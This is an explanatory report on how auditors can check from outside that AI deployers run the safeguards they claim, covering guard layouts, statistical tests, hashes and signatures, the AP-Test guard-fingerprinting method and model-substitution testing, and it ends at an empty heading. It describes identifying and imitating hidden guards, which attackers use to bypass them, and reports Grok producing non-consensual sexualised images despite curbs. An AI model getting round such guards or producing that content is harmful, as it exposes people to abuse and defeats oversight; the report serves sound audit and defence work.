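# Verifying from outside that an AI deployer runs the safeguards it claims

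## What deployers claim about safeguards and what an outsider can see

A deployer is the company or developer that offers an AI system and decides what runs behind it. Deployers of public systems usually add safeguards. They train the model to refuse some requests, filter incoming messages and outgoing replies, monitor stored conversations for abuse, and close accounts. They describe these safeguards in launch announcements, help pages and technical reports. Most readers have to take the descriptions on trust because they have only black-box access, which means they can send requests and read replies but cannot see code, model weights or logs.

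Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that users, policymakers, investors and insurers need reliable ways to check whether promised safeguards exist. This is difficult partly because an AI's reply reveals little about the system that produced it.

### One message through the system

Suppose a user asks a chatbot which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed. An input guard, a separate model or program that screens the user's words, may check the message first. It typically returns one of a few verdicts, often just "safe" or "unsafe". If the verdict is "unsafe", the system sends back a refusal without running the main model. Otherwise, the message goes to the main model, which may still decline because of its refusal training. If the model answers, an output guard may read the draft and withhold it. *Peering Behind the Shield* (Yang, Wu and colleagues,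 2025) describes this sequence and explains that deployers use an output guard because a cleverly worded prompt can look harmless to both the input guard and the model and still draw out a harmful reply.

Other safeguards work more slowly. When Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that it would keep all traffic on models of that class for 30 days, partly to catch attacks that operate across many requests. A deployer that finds abuse in its records can ban the account, but the user learns of the ban only when the account stops working.

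Real systems leave out some of these parts and add others. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared several layouts for Microsoft. In both test settings, screening only replies gave users the most useful answers of any filter-only layout, while screening both messages and replies left them less exposed to harmful content. Reply screening also delays text that would otherwise stream onto the screen, and it comes too late to stop an action the model has already taken with a tool. A deployer can therefore have decent reasons for any of these layouts, so an outsider can't assume a standard one.

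Deployers also differ in what they do when a safeguard flags something. Some block the turn. Anthropic sends many flagged Fable 5 requests to a less capable model, a step it calls fallback. In one design that Hu and colleagues tried, the system rewrites the flagged reply, possibly as a refusal, and checks the new text with the same filter.

A refusal can come from the input guard, the main model, the output guard or a rewriting stage. In the formal description by Yang and colleagues, the guards and the model all produce the same output, "refuse". A stock phrase might identify a guard, but a deployer can use the same phrase for every component. Yang and colleagues were writing about attackers, who want to know which guard they face so that they can bypass it. An auditor trying to confirm that a guard is present has the same problem, because refusals from other guards or from the model itself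 can mask the guard she is looking for.

An outsider learns even less from a message that passes every check. Anthropic reported from early data that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. Anthropic also said that in those sessions the model performs effectively the same as Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted for approved users. Someone watching an ordinary conversation would therefore struggle to tell whether the classifiers (Anthropic's word for its guards) were on.

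Some services leave traces outside the answer. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, users of the Claude apps see a notice when the model switches, and a label names the model that answered. Developers who connect their own software through the programming interface (API) get a machine-readable stop reason instead, unless they have set up fallbacks themselves. Anthropic also charges differently for a request blocked before any output than for one blocked midstream, so the bill offers another clue. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log event, so people measuring the model's abilities had to search the logs to work out which model had done which task.

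These traces help, but the deployer writes every one of them. A label naming the model that answered is one more claim.

A deployer can also run a safeguard that users can't see. Tech Jack Solutions (2026), relaying press reports, wrote that for two days after Fable 5 launched, a classifier silently weakened the model's answers to flagged queries, until Anthropic conceded that it had made the wrong trade-off and made the safeguard visible. This account is second-hand and hard to reconcile with the launch announcement, in which Anthropic promised to inform users of every fallback. If it is right, a developer whose query was flagged in those two days would have seen a somewhat worse answer, with no particular reason to suspect a safeguard.

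### Five claims inside one sentence

"We run this safeguard" sounds like a single statement. It can mean at least five things, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for the next:

1. The safeguard is present.
2. It is the named component.
3. It has the stated version and settings.
4. It covers all traffic and every surface, a surface being one route by which people reach the model, such as an app, a developer interface or a cloud reseller.
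5. It works.

In *Election information and safeguards in 2026*, OpenAI committed to showing American users voting information from its partner Democracy Works when they ask about registration or polling places. An outsider can check whether this safeguard is present by asking ChatGPT about polling places. This is harder to check when a safeguard's only visible effect is a refusal, because the model might have refused without it.

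Hu and colleagues give an example of the second claim by naming the production filter in their system, the text-moderation service of Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety. A deployer that advertised this filter but ran a cheaper one instead would still have a guard and still refuse many bad requests, but its claim about the component would be false.

Their description also includes the filter's setting. The Azure filter grades text as Safe, Low, Medium or High in severity, and their system blocks anything at Medium or above. If an operator raised the threshold to High, the same named filter would let Medium text through. Versions also change, often with little notice to outsiders. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company adjusts its models and the software around them, and they want automated monitoring for configuration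 drift. UK government testers have already been unable to confirm a final configuration.

A deployer's claim about a safeguard can be true of one product and false of another, because coverage varies. On 6 August 2026, Anthropic updated its biology classifier for Fable 5 in its own apps and on its own developer platform, and listed Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud Vertex AI, Microsoft Foundry and its own platform on AWS as still to follow. In the meantime, two customers asking the same model the same question could be subject to different versions of the safeguard. If Anthropic had not disclosed this, a customer of one of the resellers would have had little chance of finding out. Coverage also has deliberate exceptions, such as the approved users of Mythos 5, which an auditor has to know about before calling a gap a breach.

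Deployers usually support the fifth claim by citing attempts to break the safeguard. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back after a suspension, it wrote that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". At launch, it had reported that more than 1,000 hours of outside testing, under a programme that pays people for finding flaws, had produced no universal jailbreak, meaning a general method for getting round the safeguards. It also disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short period of testing. Such results apply to the system the testers attacked, and the third and fourth claims cover whether the public later gets that same system.

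A claim that a safeguard works also needs a measure. Hu and colleagues measure the share of all turns that end with the user seeing a harmful reply and the share that end with a safe and relevant one. A filter that blocked everything would score perfectly on the first measure but fail on the second. Anthropic acknowledged a drawback of this kind in its new classifier, which flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

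### Lies and mistakes

Any of the five claims can be false without anyone having lied. An engineer might edit the wrong settings file, a busy service might reroute some requests to backup servers that lack the guard, or a new reseller might go live before anyone has connected the filter. In each case the company believes its claim and would probably welcome a correction.

A deployer that skips a safeguard on purpose, to save money or to please customers who dislike refusals, poses a different problem. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assessed how well twenty mechanisms for governing AI systems in use hold up against various adversaries. Fifteen rest on technology already in commercial production, but that readiness assumes a cooperative deployer. Ansari rated none of them "adequate" against a deployer with the capabilities of a state. A hostile deployer might, for example, lie about which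 model is running, Ansari notes.

The choice of audit method depends on whether the deployer has made a mistake or is cheating. A misconfigured server handles an auditor's requests like anyone else's, so enough ordinary-looking requests will eventually expose the fault. A deployer who is cheating can try to recognise the auditor and apply the safeguards only to her requests. The auditor can rarely tell from the replies alone which of the two she has found, because a missing refusal looks the same whether somebody removed the safeguard or forgot to install it. She would need records or witnesses to establish intent.

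### The voting-information test of autumn 2026

On 14 October, Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) described work on safeguards that direct people to accurate voting information and detect misuse. It also gave usage figures, drawn from 250,000 conversations, as shares of US conversations on Claude.ai, the company's consumer app.

Twelve days later the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good published results from a large outside test. A firm called Dewey Digital had asked seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini, common voter questions taken word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. It collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported that in an October sample 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics were outdated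 or wrong on a stated fact, and that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers to voting questions had such faults, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

NPR reported the findings and the companies' replies in November, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test had used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web interface.

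Anthropic replied that the safeguard exists but may not cover the interface the testers used. The nonprofit's response raises the question of whether the safeguard works. If Claude is about as inaccurate on the web, where the safeguards should be active, then either they were not running there or they do little for accuracy. Outsiders can't tell which from Claude's answers alone. This looks much more like a gap in coverage and a disagreement about results than deceit, of which there is no sign.

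The two sides may not have measured the same thing. After the vote, Anthropic claimed in a heading of *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) that its safeguards had "pointed people to reliable sources", but an answer can link to the right election office and still give the wrong deadline. An outside view can also be coarse. In the nonprofit's data, 32% of Spanish-language voting answers fell into a single category of "a refusal, an error or no answer", against 14% for the same questions in English. Some of those may have come from a safeguard and others from a server fault.

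### Some statistics and cryptography

An outside tester has to decide when a pattern of replies is strong enough evidence to justify accusing the deployer. She usually starts by assuming that the deployer is honest and the guard is running. This is her null hypothesis, which she keeps unless the evidence is clearly against it. Her test's false-alarm rate is the probability that she accuses an honest deployer, and its power is the probability that she catches one whose claim is false.

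An auditor who requires stronger evidence before accusing a deployer will make fewer false accusations but miss more cheating. In an invented example, she sends 20 prompts. Each draws a refusal 95% of the time when the guard is on and 30% of the time when it is off, because the model sometimes refuses without the guard. If she accuses the deployer whenever she counts 15 refusals or fewer, she will wrongly accuse an honest one about 0.3% of the time. She is practically certain to notice if the guard is off altogether. If the deployer skips the guard on a random half of requests, she will detect it about 92% of the time. If it skips one request in ten, she will detect it only about 7% of the time. Accusing at 17 refusals or fewer would catch more cheating, but she would wrongly accuse about one honest deployer in thirteen. With more prompts, she could both catch more cheating and make fewer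 false accusations.

The same arithmetic applies to the voting dispute. If a safeguard cut Claude's wrong answers from 33% to 14%, and testers put 30 questions to each interface, a standard comparison with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the difference only about two times in five. With 200 questions per interface, it would almost always detect the difference. A finding of "comparable results" on a small sample is therefore weak evidence that the safeguard makes no difference.

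Other methods use cryptography. A hash is a short fingerprint that a public formula computes from a file of any length. The common formula SHA-256 always produces a fingerprint of 64 characters. If someone changes a single word in a guard's settings file, say from "Medium" to "High", the hash is completely different, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. A deployer can therefore publish the hash of its guard file today, and an auditor who receives the file next year can check that it is the same one. This check doesn't establish that the service ever loaded the file.

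A digital signature ties a message to whoever vouches for it. The signer holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. She uses the secret key to sign a statement, such as "the guard with this hash was running at noon", and anyone with the public key can confirm that she signed it and that nobody has altered it since. A false statement passes this check as easily as a true one, so the signature's value as evidence depends heavily on who, or what, holds the secret key.

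### Three views on how to check

People who work on this problem disagree about what evidence an outsider should ask for. Some think an auditor can learn enough from outside by sending well-chosen requests, as any customer might, and testing the replies statistically. Others think the deployer should supply technical proof, either a record signed by the hardware that ran the guard (remote attestation) or a mathematical proof that the computation took place as described. A third group, including Brundage and colleagues, would send independent auditors inside the company with access to its systems, records and staff. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, of which only the highest would let auditors rule out serious deception, and in January 2026 they judged that the top two were not yet feasible.

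## The case for outside testing: identifying a guard by what it blocks

An outside tester needs only a customer's account, so she can start without the deployer's cooperation. This is the main advantage of outside testing, because a company with something to hide has little reason to help. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, lists third-party assessment of the safeguards companies report as an open problem, and warns that companies may lack an incentive to give the access such studies need.

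Journalists already test safeguards this way. After the social media company X announced curbs on the public output of Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, nine reporters prompted Grok for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). The chatbot still produced sexualised images of people, even when the reporters warned it that those people did not consent. Reuters found that Grok's public account on X produced fewer such images than before. The reporters could therefore tell, without help from X, that the curb had taken effect on the public account but not in the chatbot they prompted.

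Outside tests can also run for months. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a system called AI Watchman that asks models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues. It starts a new round about every two weeks and records which pages each model refuses. The system detected unannounced changes, including one in August 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-4.1 began refusing substantially more material about Israel.

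Inspecting a copy of the guard won't show that someone has removed it from the live settings, but sending a request to the live service can. The tester has to reach the specific product being checked, however. Dai and colleagues could not query the ChatGPT website through a programming interface, so they approximated it by combining the refusals of OpenAI's models with the verdicts of its public moderation tool.

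### Detecting that some guard is present

A tester can often tell whether a system has a guard. Hackett and Garraghan (2026), in *Behind the Refusal*, sent harmless prompts to learn how a system normally behaves. They then sent prompts meant to set off a guard, and compared the web status codes, wording and response times. A guard may return an unusual code, repeat a stock sentence, or respond faster than the main model could have written an answer.

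Mindgard's *Behind the Refusal* (2026) summarizes a study that the security company ran with Lancaster University. It reports that 40 prompts per system were enough to detect the guard in all 162 guarded systems, which combined nine guards, six ways of presenting a block and three main models. The method never reported a guard where there was none, but unguarded systems can differ only in their main model, so this result comes from at most three distinct systems. A simpler method, in which a language model read the replies and judged whether a guard was present, wrongly found one in 33% of the unguarded controls.

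Some vendors make it easier to tell a filter's block from a model's refusal. OpenAI's interface returns an error for some blocks and Google's returns a fixed message, so *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a safety test for AI agents in business settings, can count filter blocks separately from the models' own refusals. Anthropic's interface similarly returns a stop reason.

None of this establishes which guard the deployer is running. Yang and colleagues introduced AP-Test in *Peering Behind the Shield* to identify the guard.

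### Probes that only one guard flags

Harmful requests are a poor way to tell guards apart, because any decent guard flags them and a well-trained model refuses them too. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) could separate the guard's refusals from the model's because they ran the guards themselves and knew the exact text of each block message. Given the same 100 harmful requests, one of their systems refused all 100 and another refused 91. The guard produced 99 of the refusals in the first system and none in the second.

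AP-Test instead uses harmless requests to identify a guard. Every guard makes mistakes, and guards trained on different data tend to make different ones. If an auditor can find harmless prompts that one guard wrongly flags and everything else lets through, then a refusal suggests that the deployer is running that guard. Yang and colleagues call the guard under test the candidate.

Each probe consists of an ordinary question, taken from a set of 50, with a prefix of 32 tokens in front of it. (Tokens are the word fragments that language models read.) The auditor runs her own copy of the candidate and searches for a prefix that makes it flag the question. The search swaps tokens a few at a time, using the candidate's internal gradients to choose promising replacements, and tries to make a single number, the loss, as small as possible:

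L = L₁ + αL₂ + βL₃

L₁ measures how far the candidate is from classifying the probe as unsafe. If the candidate assigns probability p to "unsafe", L₁ is −ln p, which falls to zero as p approaches 1.

L₂ penalises the verdict "safe". With only two verdicts it equals ln(1 − p), so it also falls as p rises. Yang and colleagues concede that the two terms are conceptually identical, but they found that using both worked slightly better. Adding L₂ raised the refusal rate of a system running the guard LlamaGuard3 from 72% to 84%, while the rate for a system running a different guard rose only to 4%. This may be because L₂ still rewards increases in p when L₁ is close to its minimum. When p goes from 0.99 to 0.999, L₁ improves by only 0.009, whereas L₂ improves by 0.023, even after being multiplied by its small weight of α = 0.01.

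L₃ keeps the probe from triggering safeguards other than the target guard. A separate safety scorer rates the text from 0 (no risk) to 1, and L₃ grows as the rating moves away from 0. Yang and colleagues used a hate-speech detector as the scorer and gave this term a weight of β = 1,000. The detector stands in for all other guards and for the main model's refusal training, so the auditor doesn't need copies of those. That one detector can represent them all is a rather large assumption, but it held up well in the experiments.

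### The two tests and the match score

To look for an input guard, the auditor sends the probes to the live service and counts refusals. The main model should readily answer the questions, so frequent refusals suggest that the candidate guard is screening her messages.

An output guard is harder to reach because it checks only what the main model writes. In AP-Test, the tester therefore asks the system to repeat the probe exactly, so that if the model complies, the output guard checks the probe in the draft reply. Yang and colleagues compared five wordings of the request on a stand-in model and chose the one that produced the most faithful copies. They run the input test first and use the output test only if the input test finds nothing. This order makes sense because any input guard would also check the probe contained in the request to repeat it.

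The auditor then turns the refusals into a match score:

MS = (min(r, r_t) / r_t)^λ

Here r is the share of probes that the live system refuses, and r_t is the share that the candidate flags when the auditor queries her own copy directly. Dividing by r_t adjusts for probes that even the candidate doesn't flag. The minimum caps the score at 1. Yang and colleagues set the exponent λ to 2, which lowers middling scores, so a system that refuses half as many probes as the candidate flags scores 0.25. They report the candidate as present when the score exceeds 0.5, which means the system must refuse more than about 71% as many probes as the candidate flags.

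The auditor can work all this out from the candidate alone, whereas earlier methods for identifying language models needed trials on a panel of other models to set a threshold.

### What the experiments found

Yang and colleagues took four openly released guards as candidates: WildGuard and three generations of Meta's LlamaGuard. For each of two main models, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, they built eleven test systems, one with no guard and ten with a different guard each. The ten guards were the four candidates, two Aegis guards from Nvidia, three sizes of Google's ShieldGemma, and GPT-4o instructed to act as a guard.

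AP-Test classified every system correctly for every candidate guard, in both the input and the output test. It did so again on 36 more complex systems based on Llama 3.1, which covered every combination of one of five guards or no guard at the input with the same six options at the output.

The individual match scores say more than the accuracy figure about where the method is strong:

| Probes built for | Guard actually running | Test | Match score |
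|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | WildGuard | input | 1.00 |
| WildGuard | any other guard, or none | input | at most 0.05 |
| LlamaGuard | AegisDefensive | input | 1.00 |
| LlamaGuard | AegisPermissive | input | 0.81 |
| LlamaGuard2 | LlamaGuard3 | input | 0.22 |
| LlamaGuard2 | LlamaGuard3 | output | 0.44 |

Nvidia made both Aegis guards by fine-tuning LlamaGuard (training it further on other data). Yang and colleagues wanted to detect derivatives as well as originals, so they count the 1.00 and the 0.81 as successes.

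The 0.44 score is also a correct result, but only narrowly. If LlamaGuard2 flags all 50 of its own probes, 0.44 corresponds to 33 refusals, and 36 would have crossed the threshold. If each probe is an independent draw, a fresh set of 50 would cross it just under a quarter of the time. The output test also depends on how faithfully the main model repeats the probe. With LlamaGuard3's probes and WildGuard as the output guard, the match score was 0.12 on Llama 3.1 and 0.01 on GPT-4o. Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to text lost in the repetition.

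They also tested the method with parts removed. Without L₃, the candidate LlamaGuard3 flagged 98% of its probes (r_t = 0.98), but a system running only WildGuard refused 86% of them (r = 0.86). The match score is then (0.86 / 0.98)², or about 0.77, so AP-Test reports LlamaGuard3 in a system that doesn't contain it. With L₃ restored, the WildGuard system refused no more than 4% of the probes. The probes also triggered fewer refusals from the LlamaGuard3 system, which refused all of them without L₃ but only 66% in a later run with it.

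The ordinary questions mattered as much. When Yang and colleagues optimised prefixes without them, systems using any one of three other guards refused between 78% and 98% of the LlamaGuard3 probes. One of these systems refused more often than the LlamaGuard3 system did.

### From an attacker's problem to a regulator's

A regulator usually knows which guard a deployer claims to use, while an attacker may not. Databricks tells customers that its safety filter is Llama Guard 2-8b, and Cloudflare names Llama Guard 3 8B in its *Usage considerations*. Snowflake has said that its Cortex Guard feature uses Llama Guard 2 to screen replies. The regulator therefore needs to confirm only one candidate, which is a much smaller task than searching every guard on the market.

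A false match makes an attacker waste effort on a guard that isn't there, but it leads a regulator to clear a deployer whose claim is false, as would have happened with the score of 0.77. The regulator makes a false accusation when the named guard is running and the score still comes out low. This is the more serious mistake, because it could lead to a fine or a public scandal for a company that did nothing wrong.

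Perfect accuracy is weaker evidence about that risk than it seems, because the candidate or one of its derivatives was present in only about thirty distinct cases in the input tests. Zero misses in thirty cases is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 10%. Even that estimate is optimistic, since the cases reuse the same few guards and probes. Yang and colleagues assembled every system themselves, so none had the odd settings, message templates and server faults of a commercial service.

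#### Choosing a cut-off

The regulator can do better than the published threshold. Suppose she builds more probes than she needs and keeps 50 that her own copy of the guard always flags. A deployer that runs the guard on every request should refuse nearly all of them, say 98% to allow for glitches. One that runs it on a random four-fifths of requests would refuse about 78%.

With these probes, the 0.5 threshold means making an accusation at 35 refusals or fewer, which would catch that deployer only about 10% of the time. Accusing at 44 or fewer would catch it about 97% of the time and wrongly accuse an honest deployer less than once in a thousand tests. The published threshold is loose because it is meant to tell guards apart. Checking that a known guard screens everything requires a tighter one.

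The tighter cut-off is fair only if the deployer's settings match those of the auditor's copy. An honest deployer might run the named guard at a more lenient setting that flags 70% of the probes. That deployer would then fail the test slightly more than half the time under the 0.5 cut-off, and almost always under the tighter one. So the deployer has to disclose its settings along with the guard's name, or the regulator has to treat a failed test as a reason to ask questions.

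In the audit described in *KBF* (2026), which tests whether services run the language model they advertise, a rejection means only that a service was inconsistent with the reference under the conditions tested. A regulator could use the same wording. A low match score shows that the live system did not behave like her copy of the guard, but not whether the guard is missing, misconfigured, or a different version.

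#### Control prompts

A system that refuses everything gets a match score of 1 for every guard. For one family of models that Zhang and colleagues tested, the configuration with the best safety score also refused between 74% and 100% of comparable harmless requests. They conclude that a safety score cannot be interpreted without the refusal rate on comparable harmless requests. The same applies to a match score.

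The auditor needs at least two sets of controls: the 50 ordinary questions without prefixes, and the same questions with random tokens in front. The second set matters because some systems may refuse anything that looks like gibberish. Suppose the candidate flags 98% of the probes and the live system refuses 45 out of 50, giving a match score of 0.84. That score is strong evidence for the guard if the system refuses only two of the 50 random-prefix controls, but almost no evidence if it refuses 44.

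The output test needs its own controls, since models refuse to repeat text for many reasons. In the first round of AI Watchman, GPT-4.1 refused 166 requests, citing the length of the text in 103 of them. Dai and colleagues doubted this explanation because the same model repeated longer pages. GPT-4.1 also sometimes cited copyright, although Wikipedia's licence allows copying.

AP-Test's probes are far shorter than a Wikipedia page, so length should matter less, but an auditor can't assume that a guard caused every refusal to repeat a probe. Some models in the study neither refused nor repeated the text. If a model paraphrases a probe, the output guard never receives the string that would have triggered it, and an honest deployer's score falls. Asking the system to repeat harmless strings as long and odd as the probes would reveal both problems.

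#### Family and version

Under the published threshold, a deployer that advertises LlamaGuard but runs AegisPermissive, which was trained from it, passes. This should concern a regulator, because further training can change what a guard blocks. A deployer could remove an inconvenient category and still have a guard that resembles LlamaGuard closely enough to pass. The substitution may not matter to an attacker, since an attack designed for LlamaGuard might well work on AegisPermissive too.

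Databricks and Cloudflare claim to run different generations of LlamaGuard, one the second and the other the third. These are the hardest guards to tell apart with AP-Test, and the pair behind the score of 0.44. AP-Test can give good evidence that a service runs some member of the LlamaGuard family, but weaker evidence about which one, particularly at the output.

An auditor could try to sharpen the test by using the sibling version as the safety scorer in L₃, so that the search favours prefixes that the third generation flags and the second lets through. Yang and colleagues did not try this, and it may fail if the two versions share most of their mistakes. She should also run her finished probes against as many other guards as she can get, because any of them might flag the same probes by accident. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) compares 35 openly released guards, more than three times as many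 as AP-Test was tested on. She can run this check on her own computers, and it requires nothing from the deployer.

### Guards that the auditor can't download

AP-Test builds its probes from the candidate guard's gradients, so it needs a copy of the guard. Yang and colleagues considered only openly released guards, citing their popularity (LlamaGuard3 had about 336,000 downloads in March 2025). They excluded rule-based filters and general models instructed to moderate, and they describe identifying a fully proprietary guard as a harder problem. The published method therefore doesn't cover the classifiers Anthropic built for Fable 5 or Microsoft's Azure filter, so it can't check some of the claims that matter most.

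A deployer could close this gap by depositing a copy of its guard with the auditor. The auditor would build probes from the copy, measure r_t, and then test the live service from an ordinary account. The deployer could publish the file's hash to identify the version. The auditor could also use the copy to test directly how well the guard catches harmful text, which AP-Test doesn't measure. A decoy would gain the deployer little, because a live service running a different guard should fail the match.

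The arrangement needs the deployer's consent or a law that compels it, which removes part of the appeal of outside testing. The auditor's copy also becomes a target for thieves. It goes out of date whenever the deployer updates the guard, and using an old copy could lead the auditor to make a false accusation. The auditor would therefore need a new copy with each release, and would need to know which surfaces were already running that release.

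An auditor might be able to use the guard's verdicts instead of its gradients. OpenAI already offers its moderation tool to anyone with an account, and Dai and colleagues ran their Wikipedia pages through it. An auditor with such access could look for harmless texts that the tool flags and other guards pass, and use those as probes. Natural probes would be harder to find than manufactured ones, but they would look like ordinary messages, which helps if a deployer might treat recognisable tests differently. Nobody seems to have tried this method to confirm that a deployer runs the guard it names.

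Fixed rules are easier to check in one respect. If the deployer shares its list of blocked terms, the auditor can put a listed term in a harmless sentence and see whether the service refuses. But two deployers may block many of the same terms, so she would have to focus on the unusual ones.

### Whether identification helps attackers more

The attackers Yang and colleagues had in mind gain a good deal from identifying a guard, because anyone who knows which open guard is in use can study a copy at leisure. Hackett and Garraghan likewise aim to help security testers who simulate attacks choose their techniques. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained imitations of hidden guards on the replies of commercial services. A regulator who adopts such methods could end up funding research that makes guards easier to defeat.

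Identifying a guard gives an attacker little help when the deployer has already published its name. An attacker can read Cloudflare's documentation as easily as a regulator can, and would learn from a confirming test only that the documentation is accurate. The probes are harmless questions with odd prefixes. Somebody who stole them could cause a nuisance by making a guard refuse things it should allow, but they are not designed to get harmful text past it.

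The concern about helping attackers is stronger when the deployer keeps the guard's name secret, because an audit report that names the guard then tells them something new. Any failed audit also helps them by showing where the guard is missing. The regulator can prevent most of this by restricting the results. She could take the guard's name in confidence, tell the deployer about a failure first, and publish the details after the repair. *KBF* is a modest precedent, since it withholds the identities of the services it audited.

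Keeping the probes confidential protects the test as well as the guard. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) examined how well a test for recognising language models withstands evasion. Suspects who had the exact probes could evade detection completely, but nearly all remained detectable when they knew only the general method. The result may not carry over fully to guards, which have far fewer possible responses, but it favours new, secret probes for each audit over a published standard set.

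Keeping the probes secret makes the result harder to contest. A deployer accused based on 50 prompts it has never seen can reasonably ask to see them. The auditor could publish a hash of the probe set before testing and show the probes to the deployer or an arbitrator afterwards. The hash would prove that she hadn't picked the probes after the fact to get the answer she wanted. She would then have to retire the set, but the search can produce new ones.

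Yang and colleagues mention a protective use, in which the owner of a guard checks whether somebody else is running it without permission. This is close to what an auditor does, and where the guard's name is public, identification seems to help auditors more than attackers. But Yang and colleagues also say their work shows a need for guards that are inherently harder to identify. If deployers follow this advice, the change will hinder outside auditors as well as attackers, and a regulator would have to rely on evidence that only the deployer can supply.

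## The case for outside testing: checking which model is answering

Refusal training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers. If a deployer answers requests with a different model from the one it advertises, users therefore don't get the advertised model's refusal training, even if every filter stays in place. This is called model substitution, and it may affect all requests or only some. Deployers usually do it to save money, since smaller models are cheaper to run, but a deployer may also reroute requests when its service is busy, with no intent to cheat.

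How much refusals change depends on which model is swapped in. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared models on ToxiGen, a set of statements about demographic groups, and found that refusals vary less within a family of models than between families. From Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-8B, the over-refusal rate rose only from 6.62% to 8.61%, and the rate of harmful replies stayed below 0.12%. A deployer that swaps one Llama model for another may keep roughly the same refusals, at least on prompts of that kind. Refusals will probably change more if it swaps in another developer's model or a copy retrained to refuse less.

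### Comparing two sets of replies

Model outputs are partly random, so two copies of the same model will answer the same prompt differently. An auditor therefore has to collect many replies from both the service and a copy of the model she trusts, then test whether the same model could plausibly have produced both sets.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a formal test. The null hypothesis is that P = Q, where P is the distribution of replies from the trusted copy and Q is the distribution from the service. They measure the distance between the two with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

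MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are replies from the trusted copy, z and z′ are replies from the service, and E is an average over many pairs. The function k, called the kernel, scores how similar two replies to the same prompt are. The formula adds the average similarities within the two sets and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. If the same model wrote both sets, replies are as similar across the sets as within them, and the result is close to zero.

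The choice of kernel matters a good deal. A kernel that counts only identical replies can detect any difference in theory, but long replies are almost never identical, so it needs enormous samples. Gao and colleagues got the best results from a cruder kernel related to the Hamming distance:

k(y, y′) = the number of positions at which y and y′ have the same token

This kernel depends only on how often each token appears at each position, so the distance between two different models could in principle be zero. But the kinds of tampering the researchers tried usually produced a measurable distance.

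In an invented example, an auditor sends one prompt four times each to the trusted copy and the service. The trusted copy answers "I can't help" twice, "I can't assist" once and "I won't help" once. The service gives the same four answers with "Sorry" in place of "I". Two replies share 2 words on average within each set and 1.25 between the sets, so the MMD is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1.25 = 1.5.

To judge whether 1.5 is large, she can pool all eight replies, split them into two sets of four in every possible way, and recalculate the MMD each time. Of the 70 splits, only the original and the same split with the two sets swapped reach 1.5. The p-value is the share of splits that give an MMD at least as large as the original, here 2/70 or about 0.03. At a 5% false-alarm rate, she would reject the null hypothesis. With three replies on each side, she could never reject it at that rate, because there are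 only 20 splits and the p-value can't fall below 0.1.

Real samples can be split in too many ways to try them all, so a program tries perhaps a thousand random splits. If the auditor can run the trusted copy as often as she likes, she can instead compare it with itself many times to see how large the MMD gets by chance. Gao and colleagues mostly used this second method and found that shuffling had similar power.

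### What the test found in 2024

In their simulations, Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 Wikipedia fragments in five languages. They altered some models by quantization, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, and others by watermarking, which nudges word choice to make the text traceable. With an average of ten replies per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against these changes.

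Complete swaps were easier to detect. The test caught every swap between families. Within the Llama family, its power varied and fell to 53% when Llama-3.1 8B replaced the 70B version. If models in the same family also refuse similar things, as the ToxiGen results suggest, the swaps that are hardest to detect may be among the less harmful to safeguards.

The results on fine-tuning matter more for an audit of refusals. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples of computer code and then tested it on the Wikipedia prompts, which were unrelated to code. They detected the change more than half the time after one pass through the data. A deployer who trains the refusals out of a model may therefore change its harmless answers as well, and an auditor could detect this without sending any harmful requests.

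In the summer of 2024, researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints, each a single model served by a single company. The endpoints came from nine companies, and each endpoint was supposed to run one of four Llama models. The test flagged 11 of the 31, including every Perplexity endpoint, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's published weights about as much as GPT-3.5-Turbo, another company's model, did.

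Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the audited companies, and all of its endpoints passed. The paper discloses this and notes that nobody shared the results with any provider before publication.

A flagged service wasn't necessarily worse. Amazon's flagged endpoint for Llama-3 8B solved 19% of a set of coding problems, compared with 17% for the original weights. A flagged service could also be running the right model, because the test is very sensitive to temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. The test detected a change in temperature alone, from 1 to 0.5 or 1.5, at least 97% of the time. A service that ignored the temperature an auditor asked for would therefore almost certainly fail, even if it ran the right model.

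### Stress tests by Cai and colleagues

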